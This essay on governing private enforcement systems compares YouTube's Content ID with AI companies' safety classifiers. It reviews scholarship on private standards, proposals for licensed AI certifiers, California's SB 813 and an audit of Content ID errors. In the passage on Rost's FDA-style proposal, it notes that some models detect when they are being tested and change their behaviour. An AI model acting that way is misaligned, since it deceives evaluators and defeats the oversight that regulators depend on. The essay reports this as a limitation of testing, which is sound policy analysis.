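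Mueller and Yoo take their evidence on speed from recent legislation. EU officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each system would serve a single purpose, and lawmakers had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared. Both the Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, assigned extra duties to developers based on how much computation went into training a model. Within months of the veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models using considerably less computation, although analysts contested the estimates of its cost.

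Mueller and Yoo concede that nobody has to adopt a voluntary standard and that companies may take their business to whichever body has the weakest rules. They also concede that large companies employ full-time standards specialists, which civil society groups mostly cannot do. This imbalance invites capture, in which those who run a rule system or have privileged access to it bend it towards their own interests. Mueller and Yoo reply that well-funded companies also capture regulators, and they suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants so that companies cannot simply override everyone else.

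They also rely on the law as a backstop. Companies that expect regulation if they perform badly have a reason to adopt stricter standards, and courts can still hold a careless developer liable. A government can also punish a company that falsely claims to follow a standard.

### Does the argument cover closed systems?

Content ID and the AI companies' classifiers are each controlled by one company, which writes the rules, runs the software and can change either without anyone's agreement, so they are not standards of this kind. Mueller and Yoo treat technology that becomes standard through one firm's success in the market as a separate case, such as CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running computations on its chips. They also warn that leaving value-laden choices to "a narrow group of actors", with no accountability or outside input, is unlikely to last politically. AI companies make such a choice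 when they decide how much biology content to block.

Some of Mueller and Yoo's argument still applies. A single company knows its own system well and can act faster than a committee. But it is faster partly because it skips the consultation that, in their view, gives a standard its legitimacy, the standing that leads people to accept decisions they dislike. Anthropic did ask outside experts about its biology rules, and YouTube has held roundtables with creators, but each company decides whom to invite and whether to act on what it hears.

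The argument from competition is weak for YouTube. EFF calls the site "the only game in town", so users cannot effectively protest by leaving. A programmer whose AI model keeps refusing legitimate work can more easily try a rival's. But competition for such customers rewards companies for loosening their safeguards, and the people hurt by an attack carried out with a model's help may not be customers.

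Congress tried an open process for copyright with the "standard technical measures" in section 512, but more than two decades later no measure had qualified. The Copyright Alliance (2022), which speaks for rights holders, argues that platforms have an incentive to stay away from the process and then point to the lack of consensus, because a platform that fails to accommodate a qualifying measure risks losing its safe harbour. Oyama attributed the lack of qualifying measures to "market diversity and service differentiation", with each platform building tools for its own service. Public Knowledge also thinks there were good technological, legal and economic reasons why no measure won broad support.

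In December 2022 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed making it easier to agree on standard technical measures. In *Standard Technical Measures and Section 512*, it asked Congress to clarify that consensus means substantial agreement, not unanimity, and only among the industries directly affected. It also proposed that a measure qualify if those industries designate it as a standard, whoever developed it.

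If the Copyright Alliance is right, this history counts only partly against Mueller and Yoo. Section 512 gave platforms a reason to avoid agreement, because agreement would create a new duty. An AI company that follows a recognised standard might gain some protection, since a court could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. But a demanding standard would also give plaintiffs evidence against companies that ignored it, so AI companies may also have a reason to keep standards weak.

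Defenders of closed systems can find their best reply in the same history. The open standard never arrived, so if the fair comparison is with real alternatives, Content ID should be compared with takedown notices or a filter required by law. For AI, defenders can borrow Mueller and Yoo's own warning about standardising too early. In the late 1980s many governments backed OSI, a set of network standards planned in advance, and it lost to internet protocols that engineers had already shown to work. Today's classifiers could serve as experiments for a later standard, but only if companies publish what they learn and let outsiders check it. Companies may fairly object that attackers would read the results too.

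### What would have to be true

These arguments justify a private system only if its errors are tolerable to the people who bear them. YouTube's low dispute rate, which the company presents as reassuring, does not show how many claims are wrong, because uploaders leave claims undisputed when they do not understand them or fear a strike, as well as when the claims are correct. With AI safeguards, the number of missed attacks may be intolerable even if the number of students wrongly blocked is tolerable.

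Appeals have to work for people who are in the right. YouTube argues that its process "provides real recourse", because uploaders won more than 65 per cent of disputes over claims from the second half of 2023. This figure includes disputes in which the claimant let the 30 days run out. It shows that disputing a claim is often worthwhile, but because most contested claims failed, it is also more important to know why so few people contest them. A single blocked AI request has no comparable appeal, so the case for AI classifiers has to depend on trusted access and on the weaker model's answer being good enough.

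The company's incentives also have to match the public interest. Oyama wrote that fighting piracy is "in the interest of platforms and rightsholders alike". That is probably true, but it leaves out uploaders with a good fair use argument. Section 512, the legal backstop, does little for them either, since it gives platforms a reason to remove too much.

A missed attack could bring an AI company lawsuits and regulation, while wrongly blocked requests annoy its paying customers. These opposing pressures may push the company closer to the balance the public would choose between blocking too much and too little. But customers complain immediately, while a catastrophe may be years away or never happen, so a company competing for sales could easily give the complaints too much weight.

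## The case against private enforcement

Much of the criticism of Content ID would still apply if the software never misidentified a song. A platform and a few large rights holders decide what millions of people may do with music and film. Critics object that those people have no say and that the private rules differ from the ones Congress wrote.

### Contracts that bind strangers

Tang's *Privatizing Copyright* (2023) argues that confidential licences between platforms and large copyright owners have replaced much of public copyright law online. Under section 512, a platform acts rather like a private court, removing and restoring material by rules Congress wrote. When it negotiates a licence that also limits what its users may post, it acts more like a legislature that keeps its laws secret.

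Because of this secrecy, Tang, once Facebook's lead lawyer for music licensing, relies mainly on one leaked contract, the standard agreement that Facebook offered independent music publishers in 2018. The agreement forbade publishers to disclose its terms, the data generated under it or, without Facebook's approval, its existence.

The contract contained rules that are not in copyright law. A publisher could have a video blocked because the songwriter had a "bona fide" objection to it. US law gives artists a comparable right only for certain works of visual art, such as paintings and sculptures, and Congress rejected a broader right. The contract also treated music on a business page as unauthorised unless the business obtained a licence. A newspaper that played a few seconds of an album in a review would have needed a licence, although the Supreme Court held in 1994 that a commercial purpose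 does not by itself rule out fair use.

The contract does not mention fair use. In 2008 John Lennon's heirs failed to stop a film that used part of "Imagine" to criticise the song's message, because the court considered this fair use. Tang argues that if the film-makers had released it only on Facebook, the heirs could have had it removed simply by objecting.

Such contracts may eventually change the law. Judges assessing fair use consider whether a market exists for licensing that kind of use. If enough newspapers buy licences to avoid trouble, a court may treat those payments as evidence that a licence is necessary.

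Users mostly learned the rules by breaking them. In 2020, churches and DJs who had moved their events online during lockdown found that Facebook was muting their livestreams. The company responded with general guidelines and said the details of its licences were confidential.

One Facebook contract is weak evidence about YouTube. Tang only infers that the large music companies obtained at least as much from Facebook, since they usually insist on terms as good as anyone else's. Tang also overstates the case by writing that the largest platforms no longer rely on section 512. YouTube won its case against Viacom under the safe harbour, and a Content ID dispute that is escalated far enough still ends in the statutory procedure. The complaint about representation is stronger, because uploaders were not a party to any of these negotiations.

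### What a filter decides and what it cannot see

In *The Emperor's New Copyright*, García makes the related charge that platforms override the statute through their own policies. In 2020 Felix Kjellberg, the YouTube star known as PewDiePie, ended a half-hour video with a few seconds of a mock Celine Dion cover played on recorder and alpine horn. Sony Music claimed the video through Content ID, and Kjellberg complained that he was losing all the video's revenue.

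A federal appeals court has held that rights holders must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But the statute does not cover a rights holder who leaves the video up and takes the revenue, so with most Content ID claims nobody has to consider fair use. YouTube tells uploaders that copyright owners are "the ones who decide" whether other people can reuse their work, but García points out that this is YouTube's policy, not the law.

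The Kjellberg case is less clear than García suggests. No court ruled on it. When the Supreme Court recognised parody as a possible fair use, Justice Kennedy warned that more than "arguable" parody should be required. García also concedes that fair use arguably protects the right to make and share a work but not the right to earn money from it. If so, a claim that takes the revenue leaves the legal right intact. Sag answers that losing the revenue may remove the reason to make the work. A critic may also object to advertisements that pay the company the video criticises.

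Sag's warning that filters encode policy choices applies at every step. Someone has to decide whose reference files the system accepts, how close a match must be, and what happens to the video afterwards. These decisions determine how much of other people's work a user can quote, even though they look like engineering decisions. Platforms can also choose whether to give uploaders the protections of section 512. In 2014, SoundCloud, a music-sharing site, gave the major record labels the power to remove uploads directly, with no explanation or review.

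Sag does not say such choices are always bad, and thinks a well-designed filter could come close to copyright's existing balance. The objection is that platforms and rights holders make these choices without involving users, Congress or the courts, and that outsiders often cannot tell what those choices are.

EFF objects that no matching system can recognise fair use, because fair use depends on context. A fingerprint can help show how much of a work the user took, but not why. It gives the same result whether a video uses a song to mock it or as background music. EFF says creators therefore "endlessly edit and re-edit lawful expression" to get it past the filter.

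The treatment of *Buffy vs Edward*, a six-minute video by Jonathan McIntosh, shows how private enforcement can go wrong. McIntosh combined scenes from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* and the *Twilight* films to criticise the way *Twilight* romanticises stalking. In 2012 the US Copyright Office cited the video as an example of transformative, noncommercial work. That October the film studio Lionsgate claimed it through Content ID, and advertisements appeared on it. According to Sag, McIntosh hired a lawyer and appealed, and Lionsgate dropped the claim but pursued another over the images alone. YouTube removed the video, gave McIntosh a strike and made him pass a test on copyright. He got the video back only by filing a counter-notice under section 512.

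Critics object that matching technology cannot apply the fair use test, and Google has admitted this. A public body's filter would have the same limitation if it also relied on fingerprinting. A person, or an AI system that can follow a video's argument, could at least judge the video's purpose. The objection is therefore stronger against automatically blocking videos or redirecting their revenue than against letting a private company run the system.

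### Unchecked power

Copyright critics accuse platforms of overriding a balance that Congress had already struck, whereas AI companies are mostly writing rules where few public ones exist. No statute entitles a security researcher to a model's help in the way that copyright law entitles a reviewer to quote a song. Critics of AI safeguards therefore have to adapt the argument and explain what is wrong with private rules even when those rules contradict no law.

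Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers an explanation based on non-domination, an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in their life at will. The power itself is the wrong, even if its holder is kind and never uses it. The usual example is a slave who may live comfortably under a gentle master, but only for as long as the master chooses. By this standard, an AI company cannot justify its power by its record of good decisions. The people affected must have a practical way to challenge its decisions and get them reversed.

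Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI against six standards, on a scale from "strong" to "failing". The voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, failed on four standards, among them non-domination, legitimacy and accountability. The companies decide what counts as dangerous, run the tests and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty.

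More openness alone would not fix this. Some American courts use sentencing software whose workings are a trade secret, and Rost argues that forcing the maker to disclose them would largely restore oversight, because experts could check the software and courts could act on the findings. An AI company can publish its test results, but nobody outside the company has the authority to act on them.

Rost alone made these ratings, using a framework Rost devised, and offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. The claim that no institution can compel an AI company to change or withdraw a model is also now too strong, since US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for a time in mid-2026. But a biologist whose questions the classifier blocked, or someone who feared an attack, still had no way to contest Anthropic's decisions, so the objection about domination holds up better than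 the claim about compulsion.

Rost studied company-wide policies, but the idea also applies to the classifiers that block individual requests. Even if Anthropic always uses its power to withdraw trusted access fairly, a security tester's work still depends on its goodwill.

Public institutions do not fully meet the standard either. None of the six arrangements was rated "strong" for non-domination. The highest rating, "adequate", went to the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI, because patients and doctors can reject a device's advice even though they cannot contest its reasoning. Sentencing software was rated lower, although judges decide how to use it. Mueller and Yoo's warning against comparing private rules with an unattainable ideal applies here. But the FDA can order a recall, so defenders of voluntary commitments would have to explain why AI companies should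 face less outside control than the makers of medical devices.

### Can people leave?

Courts have enforced standard-form contracts partly because, as one judge put it in a 1996 software case, they "generally affect only their parties" and leave strangers free to do as they please. Tang argues that licences between platforms and rights holders do affect strangers, because they control what users may post even though users are not parties to them and cannot read them. Defenders of private systems reply that users accept the terms of service and can leave if they dislike them. Those users have agreed to follow the platform's rules, but they can hardly have weighed rules that the platform is not allowed to reveal.

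How easily a video maker can leave YouTube depends on what they would lose. Someone with a single home video can post it elsewhere, and Sag thinks that even users who strongly object to a takedown are as likely to do this as to challenge it. A professional can move their videos but not their subscribers or advertising income, and the other large platforms run similar filters. García adds that if one user after another gives up fair use to stay, the norm becomes "no fair use on YouTube", and the public loses part of what copyright law was meant to protect.

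An AI customer can usually switch to a rival model, though the rival may block the same request. But the argument from consent fails completely for people who have never used the model and might be hurt in an attack planned with its help, because they have accepted no terms and have no account to close. Songwriters who have never used YouTube but whose songs appear there are in a similar position, though they can at least send a takedown notice. People at risk from an AI model can do little except sue after the harm is done.

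The copyright critics speak mainly for people whose work a platform has blocked or claimed, so they want fewer restrictions. Bystanders at risk from an attack may want more. If an AI company gave its users a say in its safeguards, it would hear from the people those safeguards inconvenience but might still not hear from the people they protect.

### What the critics would do instead

Tang wants platforms to publish clear rules on the use of copyrighted material, even if their contracts require confidentiality, and wants fair use to become a right that no contract can remove. The model is Germany's version of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lists uses that platforms must presume lawful and lets users' associations sue a platform that repeatedly blocks such uses. Tang also encourages class actions under consumer protection laws. These suits may work better than new legislation, because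 industry lobbying has shaped so much of copyright law, and even a suit that never reaches judgment could reveal secret terms.

García expects more of Congress. It could ban terms that conflict with fair use, penalise false copyright claims and recognise a "dormant copyright act". Such an act would limit private agreements that excessively burden copyright law, much as a constitutional doctrine prevents states from burdening trade with one another. García also suggests that YouTube could be required to say openly that uploaders give up fair use. This would be more honest, but on its own it would leave in place the waiver that Tang wants the law to forbid. García is also more willing to learn from private agreements, and sees Content ID as a possible blueprint for amending section 512.

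Sag is more cautious about changing the law. Platforms can bargain with rights holders because they can fall back on the safe harbours, and a law that required filtering would weaken their position. Sag prefers better-designed private systems, with penalties that rise for rights holders who repeatedly claim too much. Sag also accepts that giving the rights holder the advertising revenue may be a good solution when it is very unclear whether a use is fair.

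For AI, Rost proposes borrowing from the regulation of medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a range of changes to an AI device in advance, and the manufacturer needs a new review only for changes outside that range. An AI company would similarly commit in advance to danger thresholds and testing methods, and would have to take any departure from them to a regulator. Existing safety frameworks contain such thresholds, but the companies enforce them themselves. The proposal depends on reliable tests, and Rost notes that some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A regulator with full legal authority could therefore still approve a dangerous model.

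## The case for private systems under public authority

A regulator that had to examine every AI model itself would need to understand the models about as well as the companies do, and few governments have a regulator with that expertise. A middle view is meant to avoid this problem. Private bodies would write detailed rules and check that companies follow them, while the government would license and audit those bodies and could overrule them.

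### Ball's licensed certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out one version in detail. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private governance of AI, and later advised the White House on AI policy. His scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. Each certifier must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
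2. AI developers choose whether to join. A certifier publishes safety and security standards and audits each developer it covers once a year.
3. A certified developer receives a safe harbour. If a customer misuses its model and hurts someone, the victim cannot sue the developer under tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.
4. The commission periodically audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licences.
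5. A developer that acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence gets no protection. A certifier can also withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
6. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, such as one that ignores violations. All of that certifier's clients then lose their protection.

This resembles the bargain in section 512, but there Congress wrote the conditions and courts decide whether a platform has met them. Ball would let the certifiers write the conditions and would deny the commission any broad power to make rules. Certifiers would examine the whole company, not only individual models. They could therefore check private enforcement systems such as Anthropic's classifiers, since Ball's list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to jailbreaks.

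Ball defends the shield by comparing AI with the telephone network. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, because people can misuse such a basic technology in too many ways for its provider to be liable for every misuse. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive only about half of the money awarded. Ball argued in an earlier essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that liability can also discourage honesty. A developer that discovers a rare but serious danger may keep quiet about it so that it can later claim in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

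The telephone comparison is weaker for a company that already screens what its customers do. A phone company does not normally listen to calls for signs of fraud, whereas Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Fable 5. Ball accepts that society regulates telephone and electricity companies heavily in exchange for protecting them. He also offers softer versions of the shield. It could cover only incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or it could become a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence that it had not.

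### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Ball borrowed much of his design from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes their idea of a regulatory market. The government chooses the outcome, and licensed private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving it. Every AI company the law covers must hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it, or face penalties.

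The government might require that a model make it no easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. A private regulator would work out how to test for this, run the tests on its clients' models and tell the clients what to change. To keep its licence, it would have to show the government that its methods achieve the required outcome.

Under Ball's scheme, a company that is not afraid of lawsuits can stay out. Hadfield's scheme is compulsory, and the government decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield argues that AI companies and industry-led standards bodies currently make that decision with little public input, which she calls a "democratic deficit". Critics of Content ID make a similar complaint about deals between platforms and record labels.

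Hadfield's closest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers. FINRA writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve the rules. FINRA is good evidence that a government can supervise a private regulator, but it provides little evidence about competition between regulators because it has no rivals. Hadfield wants several regulators so that competition gives them a reason to invent better tests, and so that the government can close one without leaving the industry unsupervised.

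Much depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. Hadfield thinks officials can judge results even when they do not know the best way to achieve them. That is plausible for self-driving cars, where officials can count crashes. But a careful private regulator and a careless one might both go ten years without a client's model contributing to a biological attack, so their records would not show which was careful. Officials would then have to judge the tests instead, which takes much of the expertise that the government was supposed to get from the private sector.

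### What became of SB 813

In February 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced SB 813, a bill based on the same bargain as Ball's proposal. Fathom sponsored the bill, and Ball wrote that he had no part in drafting any bill. SB 813's liability shield was much wider than the one in Ball's paper. If a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, neither its developer nor a company using it would be liable unless the misconduct was intentional.

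The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, illustrates the problem using the example of a certified self-driving system. A company notices serious safety faults but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Fathom also told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers, itself included. The bill required the state's attorney general to approve at least one certifier, and let certifiers audit their own independence.

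Industry groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to use established standards bodies and worried that industry would have too little say. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the shield, pointing out that a company can already cite its compliance with good standards in court as evidence of reasonable care. On this argument, immunity matters most when the standards were too weak. Ball would answer that judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI, and that one bad ruling could set the whole industry back.

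McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, but the bill still stalled that year. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that Fathom planned to return with a different form of legal protection and expected similar bills in other states. A January 2026 version would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later dropped the commission. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

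The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps little of the original bargain. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations" and when to remove them. Companies don't have to hire one, and an audit gives them no immunity. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

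Without the shield, a developer's main reasons to volunteer for an audit are its reputation and the chance to show a court a favourable result. The committee's staff had suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive. That may work for companies selling to hospitals or banks, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to ask for an audit. Under a bill in Congress, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would assess the safety frameworks of the very largest developers.

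### Stricter versions

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to keep much more of the work. In the summer of 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* listed minimum conditions for any federal law. Under these conditions, the government must set compulsory standards, and developers may only advise. Compliance should create no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability, which rules out even the compromise that McNerney accepted in 2025.

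In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) turned these conditions into a plan for the few developers that train the largest models and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Under the plan, private verifiers may eventually help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but ARI would never let the government delegate the judgement of whether the framework is good enough.

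Because ARI sees no healthy market in private verifiers yet, government examiners would do all the examinations at first. In a second phase, each developer would also choose a licensed verifier for each type of risk. In the third, two private verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Officials would still do some examinations throughout, so that they kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work.

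ARI would also let senior officials halt the development or release of a model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits matter because, in ARI's account, the Trump administration already prevents some releases "based on unspecified criteria". A government that can block a model without explaining why has the same kind of unchecked power that Rost criticises in companies.

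Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also asked for public control over companies like his own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. The law would let the government block risky training. The proposal goes further than checking a company's classifiers, which do little about dangers that arise inside the company before release.

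Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can end this arrangement as long as it remains voluntary. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### Will certifiers compete on leniency?

In all the schemes that let developers choose their own certifier, the certifier's income comes from the companies it judges, so it has a reason to be more lenient than its competitors. The Judiciary Committee's staff called this an "inherent conflict of interest" and warned of a race to the bottom.

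Credit-rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many bundles that later failed. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht mainly stresses that investigators examined these failures in great detail, but only after the crash. Leicht argues that private AI certifiers would likewise have no power to stop a reckless release, and he doubts that the threat of a lawsuit would deter developers who believe their next model will transform the world.

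An evaluator can depend on a company even without charging it a fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, into an attack in which an OpenAI model took part. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. An evaluator that needs such help may find it harder to offend the company that provides it, though this does not mean that METR went easy on OpenAI.

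Ball replies that choosing a lax certifier would be dangerous for the developers too. If two companies used the same lenient certifier and one of them caused a disaster, the commission would revoke the certifier's licence, and the innocent company would lose its legal protection along with the guilty one. Careful companies would therefore avoid certifiers with bad reputations. Hadfield similarly argues that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has failed.

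This would probably deter a small certifier with a few clients. It would work less well once most of the industry used the same lenient certifier, because revoking its licence would expose nearly every major developer to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate to do that, and the certifier would know it. Revocation may also come too late for the victims. Under the original SB 813, a family could not sue if the product was certified at the time of the injury, even if the certifier lost its licence the following week.

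Making certifiers pay for harm that they negligently allowed would give them a stronger reason to be strict. They could also post a deposit that they would forfeit if they failed. But an auditing firm could not pay for a catastrophe, so damages beyond what it could pay would not make it more careful. Periodic re-licensing avoids this problem because it does not depend on a disaster happening first, but it works only if officials can tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one.

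SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result of an assessment, so a verifier that delivers a harsh report will still get paid, although the company may hire someone else the next year. ARI's scheme addresses this more directly by assigning a verifier that the developer cannot replace with a friendlier one. If that verifier's findings differ sharply from those of the verifier the developer chose, officials also have a reason to look more closely. The objection is therefore strong against Ball's scheme but much weaker against ARI's. However, ARI's scheme needs a capable government agency, and the lack of one was a large part of the case for private certifiers.

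### Where the three views part

People who would leave private systems alone, people who reject them and people who want them under public authority disagree partly about facts, such as how often the systems make errors. An outside auditor could estimate Content ID's error rate by checking a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones. But if most errors occur because the software cannot recognise fair use, auditing would reveal the problem without solving it.

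A company may not police abuse by people who help it or bring it business, such as a record label that makes false claims or a customer who lies to get trusted access. Capture is a harder problem for the middle view, because licensed certifiers give industry one more group to influence. Hadfield, though, thinks private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones.

The middle view offers less on appeals than its name suggests. Ball and Hadfield focus on how the government can discipline certifiers and how certifiers can discipline developers. A biologist whose request Anthropic blocks by mistake would still depend on Anthropic's willingness to reconsider, unless a certifier's standards required the company to hear appeals.

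Whether the systems work matters to all three views, because public supervision cannot justify a filter that does not work. Defenders hope that legislators will later copy the private rules that work, while critics such as Tang fear that private deals will gradually narrow people's legal rights. Supporters of the middle view want the government's powers in place before a disaster, but California's agency does not have to finish its rules for verifiers until 2028.

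## How often the systems get it wrong

YouTube publishes enough data to calculate an apparent error rate for Content ID. According to TorrentFreak, uploaders disputed 12.84 million of the system's 2.5 billion claims in 2025, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67.42 per cent of those disputes. They therefore defeated about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 per cent of the total.

That percentage is a minimum, because it leaves out wrong claims that nobody disputed. If 1 per cent of the undisputed claims were wrong, that would add 25 million errors, nearly three times as many as the disputes revealed. The percentage also leaves out wrong claims where the rights holder rejected the dispute. Uploaders who appealed against a rejection won 75 per cent of the time, so some rejections were evidently wrong. The share of all rejections that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely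 to appeal.

The share of disputes that uploaders win is not a completely reliable minimum for the error rate. Uploaders also win if the rights holder doesn't respond within 30 days, and some rights holders may not bother to defend a valid claim that earns them pennies. *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance* (Berkowitz, 2023) reports an experiment with Beethoven's music on YouTube and Facebook. Of the 29 claims in the study, claimants released 8 after a dispute and let the other 21 expire.

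How often people dispute also depends on what they could lose. Uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of the removals that rights holders requested through YouTube's public web form, almost twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. The web-form requests may be wrong more often, but a removal also takes down the whole video and brings a strike, while most Content ID claims take only advertising revenue, which many uploaders were not earning.

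Two posts on Kluwer Copyright Blog drew opposite conclusions from YouTube's first transparency report, which covered early 2021. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took it as evidence that "overblocking is real". The other post (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2022) stressed that uploaders had disputed only 0.5 per cent of Content ID claims and won only about 60 per cent of those disputes. YouTube's figures cannot settle the argument, because nobody checked the undisputed claims.

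### Uploading music of known status

Arnórsson and colleagues got around this problem by uploading music whose legal status they already knew. They prepared 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and one music recording, and kept them private. YouTube gave them a larger upload quota through its programme for researchers. They could confirm that Content ID had scanned each video, even if it made no claim, by intercepting the data that YouTube sent to its own web page.

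Their paper, a preliminary draft dated July 2026, reports results for three samples:

| Sample | What it contained | Correct result | What Content ID did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary | 4,000 clips of commercial recordings under copyright | Claim all of them | Missed 1,814 (45.4%) |
| Older classical | 790 freely licensed recordings of compositions out of copyright | Claim none of them | Claimed 359 (45.4%) |
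| Early 20th-century classical | 630 compositions under copyright in the EU, some of them free in the US | Keep claims on the free works out of the US | Applied 315 of 641 such claims (49.1%) in the US |

It is a coincidence that the first two rates are the same.

For the contemporary sample, the researchers took 30-second Spotify previews from a list of about 907,000 tracks in more than 6,000 genres, so that the sample included obscure music as well as hits. When Content ID claimed one of these clips, it named the right work 97.9 per cent of the time. The remaining 2.1 per cent may include correct matches to mislabelled reference files. If 2.1 per cent of all Content ID claims named the wrong work, that would be about 50 million claims a year, roughly six times the number that uploaders defeat.

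The misses are harder to interpret. Content ID can overlook a recording because the software fails to recognise it or because the database has no usable reference file for it. To separate these causes, Arnórsson and colleagues turned to a 2007 study by Google engineers of a similar system, which suggests that the software recognises between 90 and 99.7 per cent of recordings when it has a reference file. They multiplied the share of clips that Content ID flagged by the share of flags that were correct, then divided by this recognition rate:

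0.5465 × 0.979 ÷ 0.90 = 0.595

Even on the least favourable assumption about the software, only about 60 per cent of the clips it was able to recognise received a correct claim. Most of the gap must come from missing reference files, or from rights holders who don't take part or choose not to claim. An independent musician may be glad to have fans use a song, so a decision not to claim isn't an error. The 45.4 per cent figure therefore overstates how often Content ID fails rights holders who want to use it.

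Content ID claimed recordings from the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) much more often than recordings from independent labels. After adjusting for the country where each recording was registered, the researchers estimated that it claimed about 94 per cent of major-label recordings and 57 per cent of independent ones. Without the adjustment, the rates are about 90 and 51 per cent.

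More popular recordings were also more likely to be claimed, especially if they were independent. Spotify scores each track's popularity from 0 to 100. Going from the bottom of this scale to the top raised an independent recording's chance of a claim by 67 percentage points, but a major-label recording's by only about 25. Among tracks of average popularity, the chance of a claim was still 32 points higher for major-label recordings.

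### Claims on music that anyone may use

The older classical sample consisted of recordings of out-of-copyright compositions, released under Creative Commons licences that let anyone reuse them. The recordings may still be under copyright, but YouTube's rules exclude them from Content ID. Nearly half came from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The rest were mostly computer-generated piano performances by Bernd Krueger and recordings of Bach by the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka.

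Content ID made 417 claims against these videos, and 386 of them named the right composition. Arnórsson and colleagues therefore describe the matching technology as generally accurate and mostly blame poor ownership data. Their results also point to a problem with the matching. In 295 of the 417 claims, the software matched the video to a particular recording, and it was wrong every time. It might, for example, identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by someone else. Better data about copyright terms would not have prevented such a claim, because the 2010 recording may well be under copyright.

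The other 122 claims asserted rights in the composition itself. For these the data were wrong, since nobody owns the works. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims, which the researchers consider consistent with deliberate false claiming. In the data behind these claims, a piece by Haydn was listed under the name of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. *Out of Tune?*, an earlier public summary of the project by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, attributed the wrong claims to "copyright trolls". The 2026 draft gives more weight to incomplete and unverified data. That explanation fits the figures better, because LatinAutorPerf was involved in only about a fifth of the claims.

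Rights holders had set 402 of these 417 claims to collect advertising revenue and only 11 to block the video. A typical mistake of this kind would cost an uploader money but leave the video online.

The researchers used the early 20th-century sample to check whether rights holders limit their claims to countries where a work is still under copyright. Dmitri Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is in the public domain in the United States but under copyright in the EU until 2045, so a claim on it should not apply in the US. But 49 per cent of the claims on works like this did apply there, compared with 62 per cent of the claims on works still under US copyright. Among works by the same composer, the difference shrank to between 6 and 9 percentage points. Rights holders apparently list countries for a composer's whole catalogue without checking each work.

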